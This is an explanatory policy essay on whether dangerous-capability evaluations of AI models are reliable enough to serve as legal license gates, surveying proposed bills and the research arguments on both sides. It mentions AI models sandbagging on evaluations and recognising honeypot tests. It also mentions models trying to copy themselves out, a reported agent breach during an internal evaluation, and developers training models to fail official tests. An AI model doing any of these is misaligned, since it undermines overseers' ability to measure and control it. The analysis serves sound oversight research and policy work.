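# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations are reliable enough to serve as legal license gates

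## What the tests measure and what a license gate would ask of them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, these tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own. The forum is an association of large AI developers, which run most of these tests on their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted policies in 2023 that tie decisions about training and release to the results, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

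Some lawmakers now want to turn that company practice into a license gate, a legal rule that forbids a developer to release a model, or to widen its release, until the developer meets a condition. Whether the tests are reliable enough for that depends partly on what they measure and partly on how the law would use the results.

### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes how a model could cause harm, and ends with a decision about the model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the steps in between and the assumption each one relies on. Suppose evaluators fear that a criminal group with little expertise could use a new model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. Developers usually write such scenarios with outside specialists, based on past attacks and guesses about what the next model will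 be able to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose abilities vary with the prompt, the tools and the setting.

The evaluators then look for a precursor ability, something a model would need before it could carry out the whole attack. Candidates include finding a weakness in an internet-facing server and moving from machine to machine once inside. A precursor gives early warning only if the model must acquire it first, and if enough further training separates it from the full ability for somebody to notice in time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

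Evaluators cannot attack a real hospital, so they build a proxy task, a closed network of twenty machines with a marked file on the last one. The model succeeds if it retrieves the file. A failure is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy would also fail against a real hospital. This proxy does not guarantee that, because its network has no employees. A model that cannot get past the servers might still write to a hospital clerk and persuade them to reveal a password, and the test would not detect that ability.

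The evaluators then try to bring out the best the model can do, a step called elicitation. They connect the model to a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They may also allow it more computing time or train it further. If they do this badly, a capable model can look harmless.

Suppose the model gets twenty attempts at an attack. The evaluators can count complete successes, or they can record how many stages the model finished each time, which is informative even when every attempt fails. Twenty attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds one time in twenty on average has a 36 percent chance of failing all twenty (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). Twenty straight failures are also compatible, at the customary 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 14 percent. Either rate would be high enough for an attacker who can try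 hundreds of times.

The evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a duty or restriction begins. Developers tend to write thresholds in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum's example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A threshold for the hospital might be "can attack a medium-sized network without expert help". Deciding whether two successes in twenty attempts on this particular network meet that threshold takes expert judgment.

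The last step is deciding whether to withhold the model, stop training, add safeguards, or release it as planned. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this step usually involves an unstated premise that if evaluators could not get a model to perform the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. That conclusion is no more reliable than the weakest of the earlier steps.

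### Forms of test

The network in the example is one of several kinds of test, which differ a good deal in cost and in what they can show.

- Question sets, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, show whether a model has relevant knowledge and how it compares with earlier models.
- Agent tasks, in which a model gets tools and a single job such as exploiting a flaw in one program, show whether it can act on its knowledge over many steps.
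- Simulated network attacks show whether it can join such jobs into a whole operation, at least against the defenses that the evaluators built.
- Trials with human participants show uplift: how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than with the resources they already have.

Developers generally start with the tests that take the fewest resources. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first checks whether the new model scores below an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release. If that comparison does not settle the matter, evaluators test for a bottleneck, a skill that specialists think amateurs lack and would need to cause the harm. The forum's example for biological weapons is laboratory technique. Evaluators simulate large parts of the threat from end to end only when no bottleneck seems to remain, sometimes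 with novices working with and without the model. The forum adds that in practice the stages overlap and run in parallel.

The forum also concedes that automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while trials with people take much longer and produce stronger evidence about the real world. A legislature that wanted every new model tested before release would immediately face this problem, because the tests that are practical to run every time provide the least direct evidence about harm.

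### Ability, inclination and safeguards

All of these forms measure ability, meaning what a model does when someone instructs and helps it. Evaluators study inclination, meaning what a model tends to do unasked, by giving it an ordinary task that a harmful act would help it finish and counting how often it commits the act without being told to.

Whether ability or inclination matters more depends on the threat. In the hospital case, the criminals supply the intention, so a regulator would mostly want to know what the model is able to do. If the worry is a model that acts outside its developer's control, the regulator would also need to know its inclination, since a model able to attack a network may never do so without being told to. Barnett and Thiergart think this threat is much harder to evaluate than misuse. A model acting on its own could find routes into a system that no human had considered,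 and it could deliberately underperform on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, the model's bad inclination would also make the measurement of its ability unreliable.

The bare model also differs from the product that customers use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor what users do with them. Evaluators who test the finished product may mistake refusals for inability, so the Frontier Model Forum counts checking for this among good practices. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators should have versions without safety training, and the right to train them further, even where the public has only monitored access.

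Company policies mostly set their thresholds by a model's risk before safeguards. Some then prescribe particular safeguards for a model that exceeds a threshold, while others require a second assessment with the safeguards in place. A statute would also have to specify whether to assess the model with or without safeguards. Assessing it without them could keep a product off the market even though its safeguards work, while assessing it with them would leave out the risk that thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and run it without safeguards.

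### Two kinds of error

However the law settles that, a test that sorts models into two groups can go wrong in two ways.

| | The model has the dangerous capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The test flags the model** | Correct warning | False positive: a harmless model faces delay, restriction or a ban |
| **The test clears the model** | False negative: a dangerous model goes out with official approval | Correct clearance |

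These mistakes harm different people. After a false positive, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a tool, including hospital security staff who would have used the model to find weak points before criminals did. Even a short block can affect users. US export-control restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models from June 12 to July 1, 2026, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A false negative mostly harms outsiders, such as the hospital's patients, who took no part in the release and earned nothing from it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them once the error is discovered.

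How far a result should be trusted also depends on how common the dangerous capability is. As the capability spreads, flags become more reliable and clearances less so. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If 10 of 200 models are dangerous, the test flags 9 of them along with 19 harmless models, so about two-thirds of its flags are mistaken, but only 1 of its 172 clearances is. If 100 of the 200 are dangerous, 10 of its 100 flags and 10 of its 100 clearances are mistaken.

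### Four legal uses of a result

A legislature can attach different consequences to the hospital test, and a test that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The mildest is a gate on testing, which lets a developer release a model once it has submitted the model for testing, whatever the outcome. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, though a duty to test is a gate only if the developer can't release the model until it has met that duty. Twenty successes on the imitation network would have the same legal effect as twenty failures. The regulator needs to know that the evaluators followed the agreed procedure and tested the model the developer is about to release. It can tolerate a large error in the score, though it would learn less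 from the test.

If a license depends on a model's score, small defects in the test become serious. Suppose the law bars any model that succeeds at least twice in twenty attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent will pass by luck about 39 percent of the time. Given three separate tries at the whole test, its developer would have a 77 percent chance of passing at least once. Such a rule needs many more attempts, a limit on retakes, and a convincing link between the imitation and real hospitals.

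It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in government test facilities. They would have to show that an ability is absent, and the main danger would be false negatives. A draft bill from Anthropic would put the burden on the government. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A few successes on the imitation network would be enough to prove ability on that network, but the department would still have to connect them to harm on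 that scale.

A trigger adds duties, such as stronger security, without deciding by itself whether the developer may release the model. Developers use many of their own results in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a model appears to remove a bottleneck, they may add precautionary safeguards or move on to a more demanding assessment. Because a false alarm wastes some money and time but doesn't block the product, the law can set the threshold low, at a single success or even a half-finished attack. The test must not miss a dangerous capability, however, because the extra security would then never be required.

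Finally, a regulator can weigh a result alongside other evidence, such as incident reports, the developer's account of its safeguards and the findings of outside experts. Even a mediocre test is useful for this if the regulator knows roughly how often it errs. In the example of the 200 models, a flag raised the chance that a model was dangerous from 5 percent to 32 percent. That would be weak grounds for a ban but a good reason to examine the model more closely. The regulator also needs to know whether the other evidence shares the test's blind spots, because a safety report that only repeats the twenty failures adds no new evidence.

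### The law in December 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is closest to this last use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large developers in all three states must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and those in Illinois must also undergo independent audits. The article lists no pass mark for models. New York has also opened a state testing center, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

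California may go further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and to let the state order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to mitigate the risks they find, but it doesn't set a score that a model must reach.

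China has something closer to a gate based on test results, though it serves a different purpose. Under the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers that file a service with the authorities should assess its safety and submit the report. A newer national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), supports the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion, and took effect on November 1, 2025. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, to pass the filing assessment a service must give acceptable output on at least 90 percent of 1,000 test questions and correctly refuse at least 95 percent of 300 others. It adds that standards of this class are formally recommendations but become obligations in practice when regulators rely on them. These thresholds measure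 whether a service's answers are acceptable, so a service could meet them even if its underlying model were able to hack into a hospital's computer systems.

At the federal level in the United States, testing before release is voluntary, although Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts in July about how voluntary the government's review would be. Tam's *United States*, a survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists evaluations before deployment among the requirements in several congressional proposals, none of which had become law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of one of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act, is already revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that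 she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

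## The case for making release depend on test results

Some members of Congress want a license gate under which test results determine whether a developer may release a model. They argue first that action taken after release could come too late. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, usually before most owners come to harm, but someone who used a model to spread a pathogen could kill many people before anyone traced the attack. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to The Washington Times (2025). He was speaking of future systems that would perform at least as well as humans at every kind of thinking.

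Emergency powers after release would only partly substitute for requiring a system to pass tests before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous system. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a comparable power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company could shut down a system on its own servers, but it couldn't shut down copies that other people run from published weights.

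A check at release can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. A release gate would therefore not have prevented it.

A legislature also needs a way to pick out the models it is worried about. The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that regulators can observe compute fairly easily and that it correlates with what models can do. However, better algorithms can make a model more capable without a matching rise in compute, so a dangerous model may fall below a compute threshold set in law. A test measures what the finished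 model can do. If two developers use equal compute and only one trains heavily on software vulnerabilities, testing both models on the imitation hospital network could reveal the difference. But testing costs far more than counting operations, and a law that uses compute to choose which models to test would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold.

Supporters also doubt that voluntary testing will last. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review and, MeriTalk reports, expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected the same day in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He credited "good actors" with helping the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but warned that nobody could trust this to remain the norm. Developers that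 expect a bad result or are racing a competitor have the most reason to skip a voluntary test.

In August, five Democratic senators led by Sen. Gillibrand complained about federal oversight of AI models, which her office described as unpredictable, with opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) argues that a rigorous and predictable review ultimately needs a statute, so that companies and their customers can understand the rules. This supports writing the rules into law, but it doesn't settle whether the law should make release depend on testing being done or on the results.

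The remaining premise is that an imperfect gate stops more dangerous models than no gate. In the earlier example of 200 models, ten of them dangerous, the test flagged nine of the ten. A test that caught only half would still hold back five. Supporters accept that some harmless models would be delayed too, because they consider one catastrophe far worse than many delays. These counts overstate the benefit, however, because developers would have withheld or restricted some of the ten without a gate.

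### What the proposals would require

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

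The developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. Because those recommendations would depend on the review's findings, the bill would make release depend on results. The NSA would in effect decide what counts as failing. MeriTalk's account mentions no score or capability threshold, although the Commerce Department's regulations could add one.

The NSA has a veto over release if it can recommend that a model stay off the market, but every developer has a route to release if the agency can ask only for fixes, such as closer monitoring or stronger refusals. According to New Jersey 101.5, Gottheimer said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", which suggests that he has fixes in mind.

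The bill also permits deployment if the government doesn't complete the review on time. That protects developers from an agency that is short of staff or simply slow, and it puts the cost of delay on the government. But it also means that the NSA could run out of time on a dangerous model and the developer could lawfully release it. The difficulty would grow if many developers submitted models in the same month. Gottheimer doesn't think private testers could take over the job, because in his view they lack the capacity and the security clearances. (Whether 30 or 60 days suits models that change so quickly is a separate problem.)

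Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a different approach when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on September 29, 2025. Their bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Biometric Update describes the main terms:

- The program would cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.
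- Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and other technical material on request.
- The department would attack the models with techniques at least as strong as those it expects from real users and, where feasible, arrange outside and blind evaluations.
- A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model, even as an open-source release. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

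The tests would check for signs of a wider range of harms than the NSA review, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and serious erosion of civil liberties. But a developer that cooperated with testing would receive a formal risk report and could release the model however bad the report was, so nobody would decide what counts as failing.

The sponsors intended the program to lead to stronger, permanent oversight. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for that oversight based on the test results, including options for certification and licensing. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight power, but calls the duty to provide information,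 backed by penalties, a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into an active one. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill since the day the senators introduced it, when it was referred to committee. This bill and the American AI Security Act will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

An older proposal came closer to an outright ban on models that fail. The Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a bipartisan bill that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. AGORA's summary of the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), lists a prohibition on deploying risky models. The bill lapsed when the previous Congress ended.

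Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework without bill text, would require federal approval before a high-risk system could go on the market. Approval would depend on the safety demonstration described earlier, so this too is a gate on results. A new National AI Charter Authority would manage the testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the framework doesn't define an "AI company", and the article gives no standard for showing that a system is safe. Federal officials would presumably have to supply one. The framework also covers more than individual models. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

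### How a veto changes the evidence

Supporters can also argue that a gate would improve the tests it relies on. The reasoning comes largely from research on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, which they define as a regulator requiring a firm to test a product before some further step, such as release, and using the resulting data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't meet this definition because it requires testing but doesn't provide for a decision based on the data.

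Carpenter and Ezell explain why testing and a veto reinforce each other, though they don't recommend the system for AI. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would need to satisfy itself. Because the firm can't sell its product until it provides that evidence, it has a reason to keep testing after it would otherwise have stopped. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model breaks into the imitation hospital network in fewer than one in twenty attempts. If 80 percent confidence satisfies the developer, it can stop after the model fails 32 times in a row, but a regulator that insists on 95 percent would require 59 straight failures.

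The regulator also gains influence over how firms run their tests, since it can disregard studies that don't follow its methods. Drug companies earn much of their profit from their newest products, so even a successful company needs the regulator's trust for its next application. The same should be true of AI developers, which depend on a steady supply of new models.

Firms seem to be less diligent once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another 8 for review. Other things also change after approval, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the regulator losing its veto. But they suggest that a regulator should ask for important evidence while the firm still needs its permission.

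Developers' incentive to produce convincing evidence would differ between the American proposals. It would be strongest under Jayapal's framework, because a developer without such evidence could not release its system. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would want to satisfy the NSA but could also benefit from a review that ran past the deadline, so the commerce regulations would need to pause the deadline whenever a developer's submission was incomplete. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, better evidence wouldn't change the decision on release, but the government would learn more by giving its own testers the weights and the training data.

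The argument also depends on the regulator knowing about every test. In the mathematical models of approval that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, all of a firm's experiments are public, which is roughly true of drug trials. If a developer could run the hospital test many times in private and submit only the most favorable run, it would have a reason to test more, but the extra tests would mislead the regulator. A gate therefore produces better evidence only if the law also requires developers to disclose failed and abandoned tests.

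### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell set out what drug approval relies on and find that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, often lacks it.

| What approval relies on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A molecule stays the same, so regulators can pool results from thousands of patients | Further training or a new harness can change a model's abilities and risks |
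| Identifiable firms | The companies that develop and test drugs are well known | A few large developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many small ones, and companies that build on a model also affect its risk |
| Measurable harm | Researchers know the main dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur | Severe harms have little or no track record, and nobody may have imagined some of them |
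| Visible testing | Drugs in trials have a registered status, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part | Developers share little and document their tests unevenly |
| Visible development | Insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely | Computing providers may notice large training runs, but foreign developers may escape the rules |

They consider two of these gaps the most serious. One is enforcing rigorous testing and the limits on development and release. They note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that no comparable oversight of AI developers existed when they wrote. The other, which they think may matter most, is that approval works with large samples and well-defined risks, while AI evaluation has no established indicators of catastrophic risk.

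A regulator may be able to list the possible harms without being able to assign them probabilities, or may not be able to list them at all. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, helps mainly with harms that somebody has already thought of. The stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis had a similar limitation, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

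The case for a gate is weaker if tests can cover only known dangers, but such a gate could still stop a model that helps people build a known kind of weapon. Drug regulators likewise screen for liver damage even though they can't foresee every side effect. Clearance would show only that a model had passed the tests somebody had thought to write.

Another difference between drugs and AI models affects when a gate should apply. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would try to steal it for another purpose. An unreleased model is useful to a thief as soon as its weights exist. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also approve large training runs, major modifications or the operation of large data centers. The Hugging Face breach is another reason to ask this, although it involved a developer's own evaluation and no theft.

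Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves approval impossible. In their view, it could become workable if researchers and regulators developed standard ways to measure severe risks, and if regulators could see which models developers were building and how they tested them. High training costs would make this monitoring easier, since they leave fewer companies to watch and make large projects easier to detect. Countries would also need compatible minimum rules, or developers might move to the country with the least demanding ones.

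American drug regulation developed in a similar way. From 1906 the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but it could not veto a new drug. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, after specific crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics, and Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. European regulators started with looser standards and later moved toward the American ones, which is evidence against the fear that countries always compete to weaken their rules. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn similar lessons from lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting. The recent laws in California, New York and Illinois could serve this purpose.

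Gradual learning is clearly a weak approach when the first failure may be catastrophic. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may call for stricter regulation from the start. A supporter of gates can accept nearly all of their criticism and still argue that Congress doesn't have decades to wait. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits their advice best, because it would collect evidence first and ask Congress to consider licensing later. The other two proposals would give officials authority over release before anyone had settled how to measure the danger.

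### Whether a gate lends its authority to whatever passes

Critics object that a gate legitimizes every model that passes it. Hospitals and other customers might take official clearance as a promise of safety and drop their own precautions. The developer might cite the clearance in court after an accident. On this view, a weak gate could leave the public worse off than no gate.

That can happen, but only if official approval makes people careless enough to outweigh the harm the gate prevents. If a gate stops 90 percent of dangerous models, total harm would rise only if carelessness made each missed model more than ten times as harmful as it would have been without a gate. The threshold falls to two times for a gate that stops half of dangerous models, and to 1.25 times for one that stops one in five. The objection therefore gets stronger as the test gets worse, and judging it requires an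 estimate of how often the test misses dangerous models.

A legislature can also limit what people read into a clearance. It could require the notice to list the abilities reviewers looked for and the time they had, and it could specify in the statute that passing is no defense in a lawsuit. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in many fields approval exists alongside liability and other controls. The FDA monitors drugs after approval and can require new warnings or take a drug off the market. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and urged Congress to add a system for reporting harmful incidents. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no standing system of this kind, Biometric Update notes. Monitoring can correct a mistaken clearance only if the harm is still reversible when someone reports it, so monitoring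 helps least with the catastrophes that motivate the gate.

The objection is strongest when a model can be released without passing any test. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer could truthfully advertise that its model had completed federal testing even if the results were alarming. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release a model after the NSA missed its deadline, and customers might assume that the agency had found no problem. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring the developer to publish a summary of the findings or a statement that the government had not finished its review.

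## The case that the tests cannot carry legal weight

Some critics of license gates expect dangerous models to pass the tests. Others expect the tests to delay harmless models, and expect large companies to write the tests in their own favor. Both groups conclude that release should not depend on test results. The first group tends to favor stronger limits on AI development instead, while the second would mostly leave release alone and regulate how people use models.

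### False assurance

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can prove that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into the imitation hospital network, for example, has failed only with the prompts, tools and training its evaluators tried, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether those were the best available.

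A model can also learn from material in its prompt (in-context learning). It might fail to find a flaw in the hospital's server software during the test, then find one after an attacker pastes in a manual and some worked examples. Barnett and Thiergart think this makes it hard to be reassured even when a model narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task.

For misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at getting harmful work out of the model, but they don't strictly need an upper bound on its capabilities. The privileged access that Barnett and Thiergart recommend would help, but that advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but not necessarily a national intelligence service.

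A model that acts on its own is harder to evaluate, partly because it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Some researchers propose further training to prevent this. That can work where people can supply examples of good performance, such as known software flaws, but nobody can supply examples of a kind of flaw that humans have yet to discover. Evaluators can also set up a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could apparently do harm unobserved. A model that attempts harm there has revealed a bad inclination, but one that doesn't may either be harmless or have recognized the test.

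Forecasts of future models can also fail because a precursor ability and the dangerous ability it should precede may share a cause and appear together, and a better harness could suddenly improve both. If the danger is misuse, a developer caught by surprise can still test the finished model and keep it off the market. But a model that acts on its own could do damage during training or internal use, before any release test.

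In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions behind a reassuring evaluation result, three about the model under test and seven about its successors. They don't claim the list is complete.

| Model | What evaluators must assume | Can anyone justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current | They have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse, though states and other well-resourced attackers make it difficult; much harder for a model acting on its own |
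| Current | A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Current | They have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse, if evaluators have access that attackers lack; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Future | They have considered every route the next model could open | Not at present for misuse; not feasible for a model acting on its own |
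| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Much the same difficulties as with a current model |
| Future | The dangerous ability requires the precursor | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | They have brought out the precursor ability | Much the same difficulties as with a current model |
| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to act in | No, because nobody can predict its size or be sure it exists |
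| Future | They are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers must report honestly |
| Future | Their forecasts are accurate | No track record exists yet |

"Perhaps for misuse" describes what evaluators could achieve in principle. In their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart say current tests are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to reveal abilities that a model has. If they are right, a clean result can't yet support an official finding that a model is safe, even from misuse.

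Drug trials don't meet this demanding standard either, but drug regulators can often estimate how large a risk their trials might have missed. The earlier calculation showed that a model could fail all twenty attempts and still have a success rate of almost 14 percent, but it accounted only for chance under one set of conditions. It did not account for a better harness, which in some published comparisons has multiplied an unchanged model's score. Until evaluators can estimate how much a better harness would change the result, a regulator cannot know how reassuring a model's failure is.

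### Limits on development

Barnett and Thiergart would keep the tests but change what regulators can conclude from them. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their safety claims, unless doing so would help attackers, and outside experts would review the justifications. They suggest that development should stop if the tests show a high enough probability of danger or if the reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

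That rule is severe when read with the table. If nobody knows how to justify the assumptions about models that act on their own, no developer could satisfy the reviewers for any system where the risk from such behavior was high. In practice, the rule would halt those projects until the science improved.

Barnett and Thiergart also propose red lines, meaning test results that a developer agrees in advance to treat as a reason to stop. They would set these well below the level that would be appropriate if the tests were reliable, and would let work resume only after the developer had made a principled case for safety. They foresee that a developer under commercial pressure could try to escape a red line by applying a quick, incomplete fix, or by saying that the science of evaluation is too young for one result to justify stopping. So a company could try to evade the rules with the same argument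 about unreliable tests that Barnett and Thiergart use to support stricter ones.

Their other recommendations are more modest:

- Outside auditors would test a model, the developer would run its own tests, and the auditors would then review those and follow up. They would have the same access to the model as the developer.
- Developers would strengthen security against outside thieves, disloyal staff and models that try to copy themselves out.
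- Developers would keep watching their models for signs of harmful inclinations, and would support research into ways of showing that a system is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart say they have no adequate answer to how to make AI systems safe. They argue that a license based on a clean test result would wrongly imply that such an answer exists.

### Whether the model is the right thing to regulate

Critics who fear overregulation start from how many different things one model can do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast general-purpose models with older software built for a single job, such as scoring loan applicants. Evaluators know what a loan-scoring system is for, so they can compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and other evaluators can repeat the comparison. A general-purpose model may write children's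 stories in one product and draft contracts in another. A rule aimed at the model has to ignore the details that make each use risky, so it tends to rely on features that all the uses share, such as training compute, which are weak indicators of any particular harm.

SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the harm a model does depends partly on its users, the products other companies build with it and the organizations that adopt it. An assessment of the model alone leaves these out and can therefore misjudge where the harm will occur.

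They also warn that companies adapt to technical definitions. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks. A developer could respond the same way to a license gate based on test results, by training a model to do badly on the official test while leaving most of the underlying ability in place.

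The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, can look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model is never shown, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Someone building a biological weapon would likewise mostly ask general questions about biology. The hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. They think someone can always misuse a model, so a gate that required a model to be impossible to misuse would block every model.

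They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that don't involve misuse.

The phishing example is persuasive about refusals, because a model can't refuse on the basis of facts it doesn't have. It is less persuasive about dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model adds to an attacker's resources. If the hospital's defenses and the criminals' skills stay the same, a model that can complete the attack is more dangerous than one that gets stuck at the first server. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) similarly replies that some safety measures belong at the model level and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to test whether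 models can automate a whole cyberattack, so that defenders have early warning, but they object to treating the result as a verdict on the model.

### Delay and state power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing itself. They class it as nonproliferation, an attempt to limit how many people can obtain a powerful technology. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so malicious developers could ignore the license while law-abiding ones bore the burden of complying. They also argue that licensing would concentrate the market and leave everyone dependent on a single line of defense.

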